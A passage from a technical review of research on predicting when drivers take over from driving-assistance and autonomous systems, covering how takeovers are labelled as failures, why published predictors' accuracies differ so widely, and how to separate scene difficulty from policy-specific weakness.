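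The car-following test is also easier in some ways. Drivers could touch the controls once an episode had begun, so the car's motion may sometimes reflect their braking. This should matter little for alarms raised a second before the switch-off, because the gap between the driver's input and the switch-off was typically 0.08 seconds. The researchers chose episodes with and without a switch-off by different rules, and the cars were slower in those with one. They caution that their alarm rates cannot be converted into false alarms per hour.

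Drivers often take over without a visible reason such as closing in on a lorry. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked 17 people to explain each of their interventions aloud while commuting with a Porsche system that controlled only the speed. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7 percent of the interventions came from personal preference, such as wanting to go slightly faster than the limit. BATON's drivers gave no reasons, and their cars also steered, so their proportions may differ. But a driver's wish to go faster may not show in the traffic, the road or the car's motion.

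Other takeovers depend on where the driver wants to go. In the full ADAS-TO collection, 41 percent of the 16,446 clips show a turn or a lane change. A camera can show a junction ahead, but not whether the driver intends to turn there. The turn signal might show that intention, and it does not seem to be among the six measurements that the anticipation test withholds, so it is a little surprising that the signal did not help more.

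Drivers' faces can reveal such plans. In *Brain4Cars* (2016), a network used video of the driver's face and information about the road to anticipate manoeuvres in manual driving 3.5 seconds ahead, with 84.5 percent precision and 77.1 percent recall. This supports the BATON team's interest in gaze. However, people steering manually have to look where they are going before they turn, whereas someone supervising an assisted car can press a pedal to change its speed without looking anywhere in particular.

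Drivers' personal habits may also be informative, but BATON's main test excludes them by using only drivers who were not in the training data. Schwager and colleagues found that six of their 17 drivers made over 80 percent of the interventions to slow down later for a lower speed limit. A model trained on earlier drives by those six could use this habit to predict their later interventions. When the BATON team tested on later drives by people already in the training data, the trees' AUPRC for switching the assistance on rose from 0.236 to 0.454. For recognising takeovers it rose only from 0.479 to 0.532, but habits add less information when the model's input already shows the driver's foot. A similar test of anticipation would be worth running.

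The single front camera is probably a smaller limitation. It misses a van that drifts over from the next lane or a car approaching fast from behind. But in 43 percent of the 749 safety-critical takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the car was rapidly closing in on a vehicle ahead, which a front camera can record. In 13 percent, the logged data on that vehicle were missing, late or inconsistent with the video. For those cases, the video should be more useful than the car's own signals.

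Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAS-TO*, make a stronger case for the front camera. They gave a vision-language model frames from before 285 critical takeovers, along with measurements such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. In 59.3 percent of cases, the model found a useful visual cue, such as brake lights or a red traffic light, at least three seconds in advance. But they looked for cues only in events they already knew had become critical. Brake lights and red lights also appear often in drives where nobody takes over, so a cue that is easy to find in hindsight may still predict takeovers poorly.

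Too little data remains a plausible explanation. About 1,200 of BATON's takeovers belong to the training drivers, and the anticipation filter keeps roughly 40 percent of them, which leaves about 500 examples. These include turns, lane changes, stops at red lights, takeovers due to driver preference and a few close calls, from dozens of car models. Recognition needs far fewer examples because a pressed pedal looks much the same in all of these cases. If comma.ai's fleet produces close to 200,000 takeovers a day, the company could repeat the anticipation test with more than a hundred times as many examples from one day of driving.

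## Which takeovers are failures of the driving system

Even in a day of data from comma.ai's whole fleet, a takeover would not always mean that the driving system had failed. Drivers take over to prevent a crash, but also to make a turn, out of caution or, like many of the commuters in Schwager and colleagues' study, from personal preference. A predictor trained on all these takeovers learns to predict takeovers of every kind. To find out where a driving policy fails, someone first has to separate the failures from the other takeovers.

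Written reports from California suggest that most disengagements are failures of the driving system. In *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) used a language model to sort 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020 by cause. Test drivers started more than 80 percent of the disengagements, and errors by the automated system accounted for more than 75 percent. But the researchers had first removed repetitive reports from Apple and Uber. They give "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" as an example of Uber's wording, so they probably excluded many takeovers made out of caution.

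The descriptions also provide little evidence about any single event. In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ward (2024) found only 312 different descriptions in the 6,584 reports for 2023, or one for every 21 disengagements. In a safety report, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) note that some manufacturers leave out interventions they consider unnecessary, which raises the share of failures among those they report. They also note that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a vehicle, even if the software stays the same.

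### Removing turns, lane changes and stops

ADAS-TO, the collection behind Wang and Zhou's car-following test, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. It counts every switch from assisted to manual driving as a takeover, including those the system caused. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the switch. Rules based on steering, turn signals and speed flagged likely manoeuvres, and reviewers then checked the video and car signals.

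| What the clip shows | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued lane keeping or car following | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turn | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stop for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Lane change | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

Wang and Zhou analyzed 6,206 clips from the first group. They therefore excluded more than 60 percent of the takeovers before anyone checked whether the assistance had made an error.

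The sorting is imperfect. When members of the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the earlier labels, their labels matched the earlier ones 79.4 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.53. Calculated from these two figures, the agreement expected by chance was about 56 percent.

In an earlier version of the data set, Wang and colleagues used only rules to separate planned takeovers from forced ones. Four experts checked 500 of its clips and agreed with the rules on 84.0 percent. They judged that 23 percent of the clips the rules had classed as forced were planned. Many of the disputed cases combined a manoeuvre with a risk, such as a lane change to get away from another car. The video doesn't show why the driver changed lanes.

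Excluding stops at red lights makes sense in a study of how people brake behind other cars, but it is debatable when the goal is to predict failures. If the assistance would have driven through the light, the driver was compensating for a limit of the system. A developer might not call that a failure, because the manual tells drivers to expect it, but a warning before the junction could still be useful.

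Not all of the 6,206 remaining takeovers are failures either. In 65.6 percent of those involving braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, usually by a fraction of a second. This timing doesn't show whether the driver needed to act.

Most of the situations were also far from a crash, as measured by time to collision, which is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds. When the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead, the lowest time to collision had a median of 12.8 seconds in the five seconds before the switch-off and 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after. In a separate screening for dangerous cases, time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the switch-off in only 142 of 3,662 takeovers, or 4 percent.

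Takeovers outside those 4 percent can also be failures. A driver who notices early that the assistance is not braking will take over while the gap is still large, so the log will show a harmless situation. Counting only dangerous takeovers as failures would exclude those of the most attentive drivers. A better criterion would compare the assistance's actions with what a competent driver would have done at the same moment, which is roughly what Wang and Zhou tried next.

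### A human reference for braking

Their comparison uses looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. If a car drives at speed v, the vehicle ahead at speed v_L and the gap is s, looming is

Λ = (v − v_L) / s

while the car is closing in, and zero otherwise. It is the inverse of time to collision. A car that is 5 metres per second faster than a lorry 50 metres ahead has a looming of 0.1 per second and a time to collision of 10 seconds. At a gap of 25 metres and the same closing speed, looming is 0.2 per second.

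To learn how people respond to looming, Wang and Zhou took 822 takeovers after which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds. They fitted a standard car-following model from 1961 to the driving after the switch-off. For a car that is closing in, the fitted braking in metres per second squared is

b(t) = 3.21 · v(t)^0.74 · s(t − 0.34)^(−0.22) · Λ(t − 0.34).

The response depends on the gap and looming 0.34 seconds earlier. This delay includes both the driver's reaction and the car's. These are the values for three invented situations, assuming conditions have been steady.

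| Own speed | Speed ahead | Gap | Looming | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 m | 0.1 per second | 1.5 m/s² |
| 25 m/s | 20 m/s | 25 m | 0.2 per second | 3.4 m/s² |
| 12.5 m/s | 7.5 m/s | 50 m | 0.1 per second | 0.9 m/s² |

Drivers brake more than twice as hard when the gap is halved, and they brake harder for the same looming at higher speed. The proportional response to looming is an assumption built into the model rather than a finding from the data.

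For drivers left out of the fitting, the model's simulated gap was typically off by 1.34 metres over five seconds when the model was given the true motion of the vehicle ahead. Two other well-known models had errors of 1.35 and 1.49 metres. The model therefore describes how these drivers braked reasonably well.

These drivers, however, had just taken over, some presumably because they thought the car was too close, and they may have braked harder than on an ordinary manual drive. Assistance that brakes as gently as a relaxed human could therefore look too slow by comparison.

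### When the assistance lets looming grow

Wang and Zhou used this model as the typical driver in their one-second simulations of assisted driving. Each simulation starts from the car's real position and speed, and the vehicle ahead moves as it really did. They call the amount by which real looming exceeds the simulated value excess looming:

D(t) = max(0, Λ_real(t) − Λ_simulated(t)).

If the assistance does nothing for a second in the first situation in the table, the gap shrinks to 45 metres and looming rises to 5/45, or 0.111 per second. If the simulated driver would have slowed by 1 metre per second in that time, the gap would be about 45.4 metres and looming would be 4/45.4, or 0.088 per second. Excess looming is then 0.023 per second.

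The test used 1,887 closing episodes, 619 from before a takeover and 1,268 in which the assistance stayed on, all divided into quarter-second intervals. The statistical model controlled for closing speed, looming, its rate of change and the car's speed, among other things.

Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of a switch-off in the next quarter-second by 20 percent (95 percent interval, 11 to 31 percent). About 1.8 percent of the 17,013 intervals ended in a switch-off. Starting from that rate, a rise in excess looming from zero to 0.0146 per second, which only a tenth of the intervals exceeded, would increase the probability to about 2.4 percent. The effect is real but small, which fits the slight rise in AUC from adding excess looming.

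The association was slightly stronger without the five drivers who had contributed most. It was weaker but still positive among episodes from the same drives, at 12.5 percent per 0.01. Comparing episodes within drives matters because cautious drivers might happen to own cars with slow assistance, which could produce an association across drivers even if nobody reacted to looming.

This association alone does not show that the assistance failed. Excess looming was above zero in 79 percent of the intervals, nearly all of which had no takeover. Either the assistance is almost always a little slow or the reference brakes a little hard, so a positive value cannot serve as a failure label. Wang and Zhou do not propose a cut-off.

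The researchers also selected the two groups by different rules, which adds to the doubt. For takeovers, they used the closing episode in progress when the system was switched off. For comparison, they used the first suitable episode in a ten-second stretch without driver input. The statistical model adjusts for the takeover group's lower starting speed (a median of about 17 metres per second against 22.5), but it cannot adjust for every difference between slow and fast traffic.

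The result also doesn't depend much on how the human driver is modeled. Both alternative car-following models improved the AUC by about the same amount. A version that assumed the vehicle ahead would keep a constant speed raised it by 0.014 instead of 0.009, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In that version, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead increases excess looming even if the assistance responds perfectly. A decision-tree model given only the last second of motion predicted about as well. Excess looming may therefore be a convenient summary of a worsening approach to the vehicle ahead, whoever is responsible.

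Even a perfect measure of late braking would miss other failures, such as a car drifting out of its lane or braking for no reason. Wang and Zhou also state that their observations do not establish what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

### Looking for an improbable road user

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, looked for the cause of a disengagement in the behaviour of other road users. They wanted to retrain a driving policy on its disengagements without wasting effort on those unrelated to the policy. They assume that a policy trained by trial and error copes with situations like those in its training and fails in unfamiliar ones. If a nearby road user did something the policy had rarely encountered, that behaviour is the likely cause. Otherwise, the method classes the disengagement as "casual".

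The method examines each road user in the recording:

1. A prediction model, trained on the trajectories from the policy's own training, generates 1,000 positions where the road user might be one second later.
2. A smoothing method turns these positions into a probability distribution.
3. If the road user's real position has a probability below 0.01 percent, the behaviour counts as improbable.
4. The earliest such moment marks the start of the reason, and the disengagement marks its end.

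In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian who would normally have let the car pass speeds up instead. In another, the method selects the one vehicle that overtakes and cuts in, and not a row of parked cars. The threshold is very strict for 1,000 samples, since an event with a probability of 0.01 percent would occur an average of 0.1 times in that many samples. Results in borderline cases must therefore depend heavily on the smoothing.

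The team sorted 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou into four classes. From these, they rebuilt 100 dangerous crossings and 100 cut-ins in the driving simulator CARLA. They then analysed and retrained a policy they had trained in CARLA themselves, so the experiment did not include the robotaxis' own software.

The test for casual disengagements used 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each as if a driver had intervened for no particular reason. The method found no improbable road user in 2,221 of them, or 92.5 percent. The test for other disengagements unrelated to the policy used simulated drives with garbage on the road. A second planner that could detect the garbage stood in for the human driver and stopped the car. The method found no improbable road user in 568 of 600 frames, or 94.7 percent.

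Both figures measure how often the method correctly finds no policy failure, so a method that never found one would score 100 percent on both. The paper does not report what share of true policy failures the method recognises, and gives only examples for the 200 crossings and cut-ins.

The 92.5 percent is also a rate per frame, but a real recording has many frames, and the method assigns a reason if any one of them contains an improbable position. Five seconds of recording at two frames per second contain ten frames. If errors were independent, the method would wrongly assign a reason to 1 − 0.925^10, or 54 percent, of casual disengagements. Errors in neighbouring frames usually occur together, so the true share would be lower, but probably well above 7.5 percent.

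Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to ignore everything more than 20 metres away, which raised the success rate to 99.7 percent. But a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, so the rule would also exclude many vehicles that a driver has good reason to worry about. In the earlier version of ADAS-TO, in 71 percent of the takeovers where the radar detected a vehicle ahead, that vehicle was at least 20 metres away.

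The evidence is better that the method finds useful moments when a reason does exist. The team retrained the policy in simulations that began to vary at the moment the method identified. The policy then passed 82 percent of the crossings and 81 percent of the cut-ins, compared with 55 and 58 percent after training on plain replays. When the variation started at random moments, the policy passed only about half. Starting it at the disengagement itself brought almost no improvement, which suggests that the trouble usually begins earlier.

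A bigger problem is how the method defines a failure. If a policy brakes late for an ordinary queue, every other car behaves as expected, so the method calls the takeover casual, even though excess looming would register the fault. If a cyclist does something strange and a nervous driver takes over, the method counts a policy failure even if the policy would have coped. The garbage test is also a problem, because a car that fails to detect an obstacle has certainly failed. Zhou and colleagues exclude such cases because their policy only chooses actions and does not include perception. For an end-to-end network, those 600 frames should count as failures.

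### Simulating the drive without the takeover

A company that can run its own software can test what a takeover prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo does this. After a disengagement, engineers give the same software version the recorded sensor data and simulate how the car would have continued. They then check whether the simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.

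The simulation can show an overlap even when there would have been no collision on the road. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind drives into it, because that vehicle follows its recorded path and its driver had no need to brake. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how a human would have reacted. The model gives one response for each situation, so it cannot represent a driver who happened to be looking at a phone.

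The results cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all from 2019. More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. In 27 cases the takeover prevented a contact, and in two more it made a real contact less severe. Waymo does not give the total number of disengagements, but if 27 is less than 0.1 percent of them, there were more than 27,000, or at least one every 226 miles.

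Bloomfield and colleagues cite a much higher figure, also from simulations by Google and Waymo, in which about one in five reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. Both figures can be right because they cover different sets of disengagements. The one in five refers to those reported under California's narrower former rule, while the Phoenix figure covers every disengagement, and Schwall and colleagues write that only a tiny fraction of these were related to safety. The software, years and roads may also have differed. By these figures, a predictor trained on the California set would learn from takeovers that were about 200 times as likely to have prevented a collision as those in the Phoenix set.

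A collision is also a poor definition of a policy failure. In one simulated case, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road at night. Waymo's software braked the vehicle to a full stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The takeover was valuable, but the policy made no obvious mistake. Nearly all the actual and simulated contacts involved an error by another road user. A policy can also fail without hitting anyone, for example by blocking a junction or driving through a red light on an empty street.

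Some cases fall in between. In two of the simulations, a pedestrian or cyclist moved slowly into the side of the stationary Waymo car. Schwall and colleagues suggest that the car may have stopped in a way the other person did not expect, which is a weakness even if the car had the right to stop.

Twenty-seven prevented contacts in 6.1 million miles are far too few to train a predictor. Waymo also looks for near misses in these simulations, which would supply more examples, but the paper does not count them. Outside researchers can seldom use the method because they would need the software that was driving. About two thirds of the clips in ADAS-TO come from factory systems, which only their manufacturers could run again.

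## Why reported accuracy differs so widely

The studies differ in which takeovers they count as failures, what data the predictor receives, which ordinary driving it has to tell apart from failures, and how the researchers separated training from test data. None of the predictors in the table uses raw data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

| Predictor | Inputs | Failure label | Who drove | Negative examples | Split | Result |
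|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues | front camera, past speed and steering | large gap from the human's driving within 2 s | humans | all other windows | three equal parts, separation by drive not stated | safety gain of 153.7% with 25% manual driving (loose thresholds) |
| Fridman and colleagues | steering angles of Autopilot and a second network | any switch to manual driving | Autopilot, with ordinary drivers | other Autopilot driving, probably as many windows | threshold chosen on the scored windows | 90.4% accuracy |
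| Kuhn, all three inputs | front camera, car's motion, planned trajectories | any disengagement, up to 10 s ahead | BMW prototypes, with safety drivers | equal number of random undisturbed sequences | 80/10/10, apparently by sequence | AUC 0.956 |
| Kahn and colleagues | front camera, next actions | a person stops the robot | sidewalk robot | rest of the log | new sidewalks | 87.5 m between disengagements |
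| openpilot's own predictor | mainly road video | takeover within 3 s | volunteers' cars | as in the next row | five of BATON's test drives | AUPRC 0.293 (base rate 0.122) |
| Wang and colleagues, recognition | car's signals, including driver inputs | takeover within 3 s | volunteers' cars | assisted driving away from any transition | by driver | AUPRC 0.478 (base rate 0.120) |
| Wang and colleagues, anticipation | the same without driver-override signals | the same, at least 1 s before the driver's first input | volunteers' cars | the same | by driver | AUPRC 0.056 to 0.070 (base rate 0.035) |
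| Wang and Zhou | speed and distance to the vehicle ahead | switch-off in the next quarter-second | volunteers' cars | similar approaches without a switch-off | by driver | AUC 0.756 to 0.765 |

No published disengagement predictor for road vehicles seems to use raw lidar data, so lidar can't explain why some of these predictors do so much better than others. Kuhn mentions lidar as a possible extra input, and elsewhere in the thesis uses it for the narrower task of predicting how well an object detector will work with each of its sensors.

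The predictors that do use raw lidar are for outdoor robots. Ji and colleagues combined lidar with camera images and the planned path of a small robot that drives between rows of maize, where leaves often block one of the sensors. *GrASPE* (2022) combines 3D lidar, camera images and the robot's recent speeds. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023), also about field robots, names these two as the earlier methods most similar to its own.

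### The gap on a common scale

The largest contrast is between BMW's AUC of 0.956 and BATON's AUPRC of 0.056 to 0.070 for anticipation. Part of this gap exists only because the two results use different metrics. If we again assume that the scores of positive and negative windows follow two bell curves of equal width, BATON's results correspond to AUCs of about 0.62 to 0.67, and the BMW system would have an AUPRC of about 0.64 at BATON's base rate.

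The gap is still very large. Kuhn's use of equal numbers of failures and successes doesn't explain it either, because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate.

The highest AUC that Wang and colleagues report for takeovers is 0.877, from a single run in which the trees received the driver's inputs, including braking, and even the on/off flags that define the label. BMW's system scored higher, although most of its test windows ended seconds before the disengagement. Predicting a disengagement should be harder than recognizing one that has already begun, which suggests that the BMW test was easier in some other way.

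### Access to the driver's inputs

Whether a model uses the driver's inputs is the only difference that has been tested directly. Without those inputs, the performance of BATON's tree-based models fell almost to the base rate. This difference explains little of BMW's higher accuracy, though, because the fused system was already accurate seven seconds before a disengagement, when few safety drivers can have begun to brake.

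### Which ordinary driving serves as the comparison

Kuhn's random success sequences may include more easy roads than the failure sequences. If so, a predictor could score well just by recognising the type of road.

Suppose 80 percent of failure sequences come from busy city streets, but only 30 percent of success sequences do. A predictor that outputs a high value on such streets and a low one everywhere else ranks the failure higher in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of pairs of one failure and one success. Another 38 percent are ties, which count half. The AUC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, although the output contains no information about what will happen next. If the failures and successes came from the same mix of roads, the same predictor would have an AUC of 0.5.

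Kuhn's results suggest that cues of this kind help. The classifier that used only the length and curvature of a single planned trajectory had an AUC of 0.719, higher than BATON's converted scores. But planned speed differed by only about 10 percent between failures and successes, far too little to produce an AUC of 0.956 by itself. A camera shows much more about a road than its speed, including crossings, traffic lights and parked cars. Kuhn did not repeat the test with failures and successes from similar roads.

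BATON's negatives are much more similar to its positives. For the three-second horizon, Wang and colleagues took at most 90 negative windows per event from each drive, so every negative comes from a drive that also had an event. Recognising the driver, the car or the weather therefore does little to help a model tell positives from negatives.

The same moment can have opposite labels in the two data sets. A window that ends six seconds before a takeover is a failure by Kuhn's rule, but it can be a negative in BATON, because the team left out only windows with a transition in the following five seconds or the preceding two. An early warning about a difficult stretch of road can therefore be a success in the BMW test and a false alarm in BATON's.

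Wang and Zhou took their comparison episodes from the same drives and looked for similar starting speeds, although the median speeds still differed. Their AUC of about 0.76 lies between the other two results, but their task also differed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of closer matching. The choice of negatives could plausibly explain much of the gap between BMW and BATON, but none of these studies measured its effect.

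### Places in both the training and test data

Neither Kuhn's thesis nor the abstract of *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* mentions separating training and test data by place or by drive. The cars drove around Munich for months, so they probably passed some junctions many times.

If two disengagements happened at the same junction and one is in the test set, a random 80/20 split puts the other in the training set 80 percent of the time. If three happened there, at least one of the other two is in the training set 96 percent of the time.

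Choosing negative examples at random makes this problem worse. Ten random seconds of undisturbed driving are unlikely to show that junction, so nearly all the training sequences from there may have the label "failure". An image network could then classify the test sequence correctly by recognising the buildings. Adding trouble-free drives through the same junction, or keeping the whole junction out of the training data, would remove much of this advantage.

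BATON's main test uses drivers, and almost always cars, that are not in the training data. When Wang and colleagues instead tested on later drives by people in the training data, the AUPRC for recognising takeovers rose from 0.280 to 0.414 for a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. These drivers probably drove many of the same roads again, so familiar places may have helped.

However, the same network scored 0.436 on a third split, which held out whole car models and nearly all of their drivers. The mix of drivers in the test set can therefore matter as much as familiarity with them. Having the same places in the training and test data probably raised BMW's score too, but there is no good estimate of how much.

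### Safety drivers and car owners

BMW's safety drivers took over when they considered a situation too dangerous or complex. The car owners in BATON also took over to make ordinary turns or because they preferred to drive, and the recordings may not show these reasons in advance.

Zhao and colleagues point out that imperfect supervision by safety drivers adds false positives and false negatives to disengagement data. The maize robot's failure labels are cleaner because Ji and colleagues counted a failure only when the robot could not continue its task without help.

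The owners' mixed reasons for taking over could explain the whole gap only if about one in ten of BATON's takeovers were predictable. This estimate uses the bell-curve assumption and supposes that those takeovers were as predictable as BMW's disengagements, while the others looked exactly like ordinary driving. If a third were predictable, the AUPRC would be about 0.2, or three times BATON's best result of 0.07.

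Drivers' reasons for taking over could explain the whole gap in reported accuracy only if a very high share of takeovers came without warning signs. Personal preference accounted for only about half of the interventions in Schwager and colleagues' study, and some turns, lane changes and stops should be partly predictable from the road. Drivers' reasons therefore probably explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

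The calculation also assumes that BATON's models captured all the available signal, but they had only about a quarter as many suitable training examples as Kuhn's, and those examples came from dozens of car models instead of a single fleet.

### Nine minutes of false alarms per hour

Even if BMW's AUC came entirely from foresight, the balanced test data would hide how rare disengagements are. Suppose a car disengages r times per hour, each time after a seven-second warning window. Suppose also that the system catches 86 percent of failure windows and raises a false alarm in 15 percent of the others, close to what Kuhn reports for seven seconds ahead. In each hour, the alarm is then on for

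- 0.86 × 7r seconds before disengagements, and
- 0.15 × (3600 − 7r) seconds at other times.

With one disengagement per hour, the alarm is correct for 6 seconds and false for 539, so only 1.1 percent (6/545) of the alarm time precedes a disengagement. All three rates in the table are assumptions.

| Assumed disengagements | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarmed time before a disengagement |
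|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per hour | 120 s | 8.7 min | 19% |
| 1 per hour | 6 s | 9.0 min | 1.1% |
| 1 in 400 hours | 0.015 s | 9.0 min | 0.003% |

The first rate is close to that of BATON's volunteers. The last corresponds to the 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles that Hong and colleagues give for Waymo and Cruise together, again assuming a speed of 25 miles per hour. At that rate, the system would produce 60 hours of false alarms for each disengagement.

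If there is one disengagement per hour, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.17 percent, about a ninetieth of the assumed value, for alarms to be correct during half of the time they are on. Kuhn's test was too small to confirm such a low rate, because its roughly 262 success sequences add up to only 44 minutes of driving. BATON's test drives contain about 16 hours of assisted driving, enough for Wang and colleagues to measure recall at one false alarm per hour.

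If the BMW system's threshold were raised until it gave only one false alarm per hour, its recall would be roughly a quarter under the bell-curve assumption. This is a long extrapolation, but the result is close to the 28 percent of takeovers that BATON's tree models detected under the same limit.

### Running both protocols on one data set

Fridman and colleagues' comparison of steering angles is the only method in the table with published results from two fleets, but too much changed between the two tests to explain its drop in accuracy. A better experiment would keep the recordings and the type of model fixed and change only the protocol. BATON is the easier place to start, because its prepared signals, windows and splits are public. The driver's inputs would stay hidden throughout, and every positive window would end at least a second before the first of them. Starting from the existing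 anticipation test, researchers could make three changes:

1. Use Kuhn's ten-second labels, and draw the negatives at random from driving far from any takeover.
2. Split the sequences at random instead of by driver.
3. Keep only the takeovers that reviewers judge to be failures of the assistance.

These changes may reinforce one another, as random negatives and shared places probably do, so the researchers should test all eight combinations. If the first two changes raised the AUC from about 0.65 to above 0.9, the protocol would explain most of BMW's lead. If only the third did, the drivers' reasons would explain it better. If none helped, the likely causes would be BATON's small number of examples or something specific to BMW's fleet. The existing 92 test takeovers would be enough to detect a rise that large, because an AUC near 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.03. The third change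 would leave fewer takeovers, so testing it would require more recordings.

BMW could run the reverse test by holding out whole junctions, taking the success sequences from the same junctions at similar speeds, and ending each window a second before the safety driver's first input. BMW could do this more easily than outside users of BATON, because Wang and colleagues removed the GPS coordinates from BATON's data to protect the drivers' privacy.

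## Policy weakness or scene difficulty

Holding out whole junctions would show whether a predictor works in new places, but not whether it has learned anything about the software that was driving. If it gives a busy junction a high score, it may have learned that BMW's policy handles such junctions badly, or only that they are hard for everyone.

Hecker and colleagues expected failures to depend on both the driving model and the scene. They guessed that driving models fail more often in heavy traffic, at complex intersections and in bad weather, but wrote that drivability depends on the particular system. They did not claim that their predictor would work for any other driving model, and left new models to future work.

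### Scene, policy and driver

The chance of a disengagement depends on the scene s, the policy k and the supervising human d. If p is that chance, its log-odds can be split into

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = m + a(s) + b(k) + c(s, k) + e(d).

Here m is the overall average. The scene term a(s) is high for a scene where every policy does badly, and the policy term b(k) is high for a policy that does badly in every scene. The interaction c(s, k) is the policy-specific weakness, meaning how much worse policy k does in scene s than the other terms predict. The driver term e(d) is high for a driver who takes over readily. The scene, policy and driver terms each average to zero. The interaction averages to zero over the policies in each scene and over the scenes for each policy.

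Without the interaction and driver terms, this is a standard model from educational testing. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies it to language models, setting the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the language model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Applied to driving, it would make a better policy better by the same amount in every scene, so no policy could have its own weakness in particular scenes.

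Suppose two policies each make an unprotected left turn and drive through a set of roadworks many times with the same safety driver. The table gives invented disengagement rates, with the log-odds in brackets.

| | Left turn | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% (−1.39) | 5% (−2.94) |
| Policy B | 5% (−2.94) | 20% (−1.39) |

Every row and every column averages −2.17. The scenes are equally hard on average and the policies equally good, so the scene and policy terms are zero. Only the interaction term varies. It is +0.78 for A at left turns and for B at roadworks, and −0.78 for the other two combinations. A more cautious driver with e(d) = 0.69 would double the odds for every combination and raise A's rate at left turns from 20 to 33 percent.

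The split depends on which policies are compared. If B were as bad as A at left turns, the same 20 percent would count as scene difficulty. The split also depends on measuring risk in log-odds. An update that halves the odds everywhere lowers a 50 percent risk to 33 percent and a 2 percent risk to 1 percent. In percentage points, the update seems to help much more in the first scene than in the second, even though only the policy term has changed.

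### Why one policy's log is not enough

Nearly all the predictors in the earlier sections learned from one driving system, or from a mixture of systems without a label for which was driving. If only policy A drove, the log gives an estimate of

m + b(A) + a(s) + c(s, A)

for each scene, after allowing for the driver. Adding any number to a(s) and subtracting it from c(s, A) leaves the sum unchanged, so no amount of driving by A can separate the two. The driver term is easier, because several safety drivers can supervise the same policy on the same roads.

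A's log does not show whether a predictor fitted to it will work on policy B. A predictor that only recognises left turns and roadworks can fit the log perfectly by outputting 0.20 for left turns and 0.05 for roadworks. With equal numbers of passes, its AUC is 0.67. If left turns are hard for any policy, it will have the same AUC on B. If A is weak at left turns and B at roadworks, as in the table, its AUC on B will be 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

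The predictor's 0.20 includes A's weakness, if there is one, but the predictor contains no representation of the policy that would let anyone subtract that weakness.

### What would separate the terms

The most direct test is to let two policies, A and B, drive the same scenes. A researcher would train one predictor on A's failures and another on B's, then test both on new drives by B. If both predictors do equally well, they learned scene difficulty. If the one trained on A does much worse, it learned something specific to A.

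Measuring the interaction on a road takes a lot of driving. With 100 passes for each of the four combinations in the table, the interaction would be about four standard errors from zero. If disengagements were a hundred times rarer, it would take about 10,000 passes per combination to get the same four standard errors. Simulators make that many passes practical, and they can start both policies in exactly the same situation, though after a few seconds the policies will have steered the car to different places.

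A software update is a natural occasion for the test, since the fleet, the roads and often the safety drivers stay the same. The developer would leave the old predictor unchanged and check whether its scores still match the new version's disengagements. Running both versions during the same weeks would keep a change of season or route from being mistaken for an effect of the update. No published study seems to have done this with a disengagement predictor for cars.

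If a predictor's high scores also coincide with hard braking and near misses in ordinary manual driving, the places where they occur are probably hard for everyone. The manual driving has to come from separate trips, because a driver who takes over starts with the speed and gap that the automation left. When the cars in Wang and Zhou's data were closing in on a vehicle ahead, the time to collision usually fell further after the switch-off, and that danger may still have come from the assistance braking late.

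Removing the policy's outputs from the predictor's input is the easiest test, but also the least conclusive. If accuracy falls without the planned trajectories, they may have helped only by providing information about the scene, such as a junction outside the camera's view. If accuracy stays the same, the predictor may still have learned the policy's weaknesses from the images, because the image largely determines what the car does next when the policy is fixed.

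### Predictors moved to another policy

The closest thing to a policy swap in driving is in Waymo's *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022). Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a model to score the difficulty of recorded scenes, then used the scores for a planner that had played no part in the training.

Waymo regularly replays recorded drives in simulation with planners still under development. The team used these simulations to train a model to predict whether the planner would cause a collision or a near miss. They pooled the results of several planners from different regions and didn't tell the model which one was driving, to average out the planners' individual weaknesses. In the terms above, they tried to estimate a(s) alone. The input was a summary of two top-down pictures, one showing the recorded car's path and the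 other showing the road and the other road users' paths. The training set had 5,600 failures and 80,000 successes.

Bronstein and colleagues then trained a new planner by imitation and tested it on 20,000 random ten-second scenes. The rates at which it collided, left its route or left the road all rose clearly with the difficulty score, although the model that produced the score had learned only from collisions and near misses. They conclude that scenes that challenge one set of planners are likely to challenge another.

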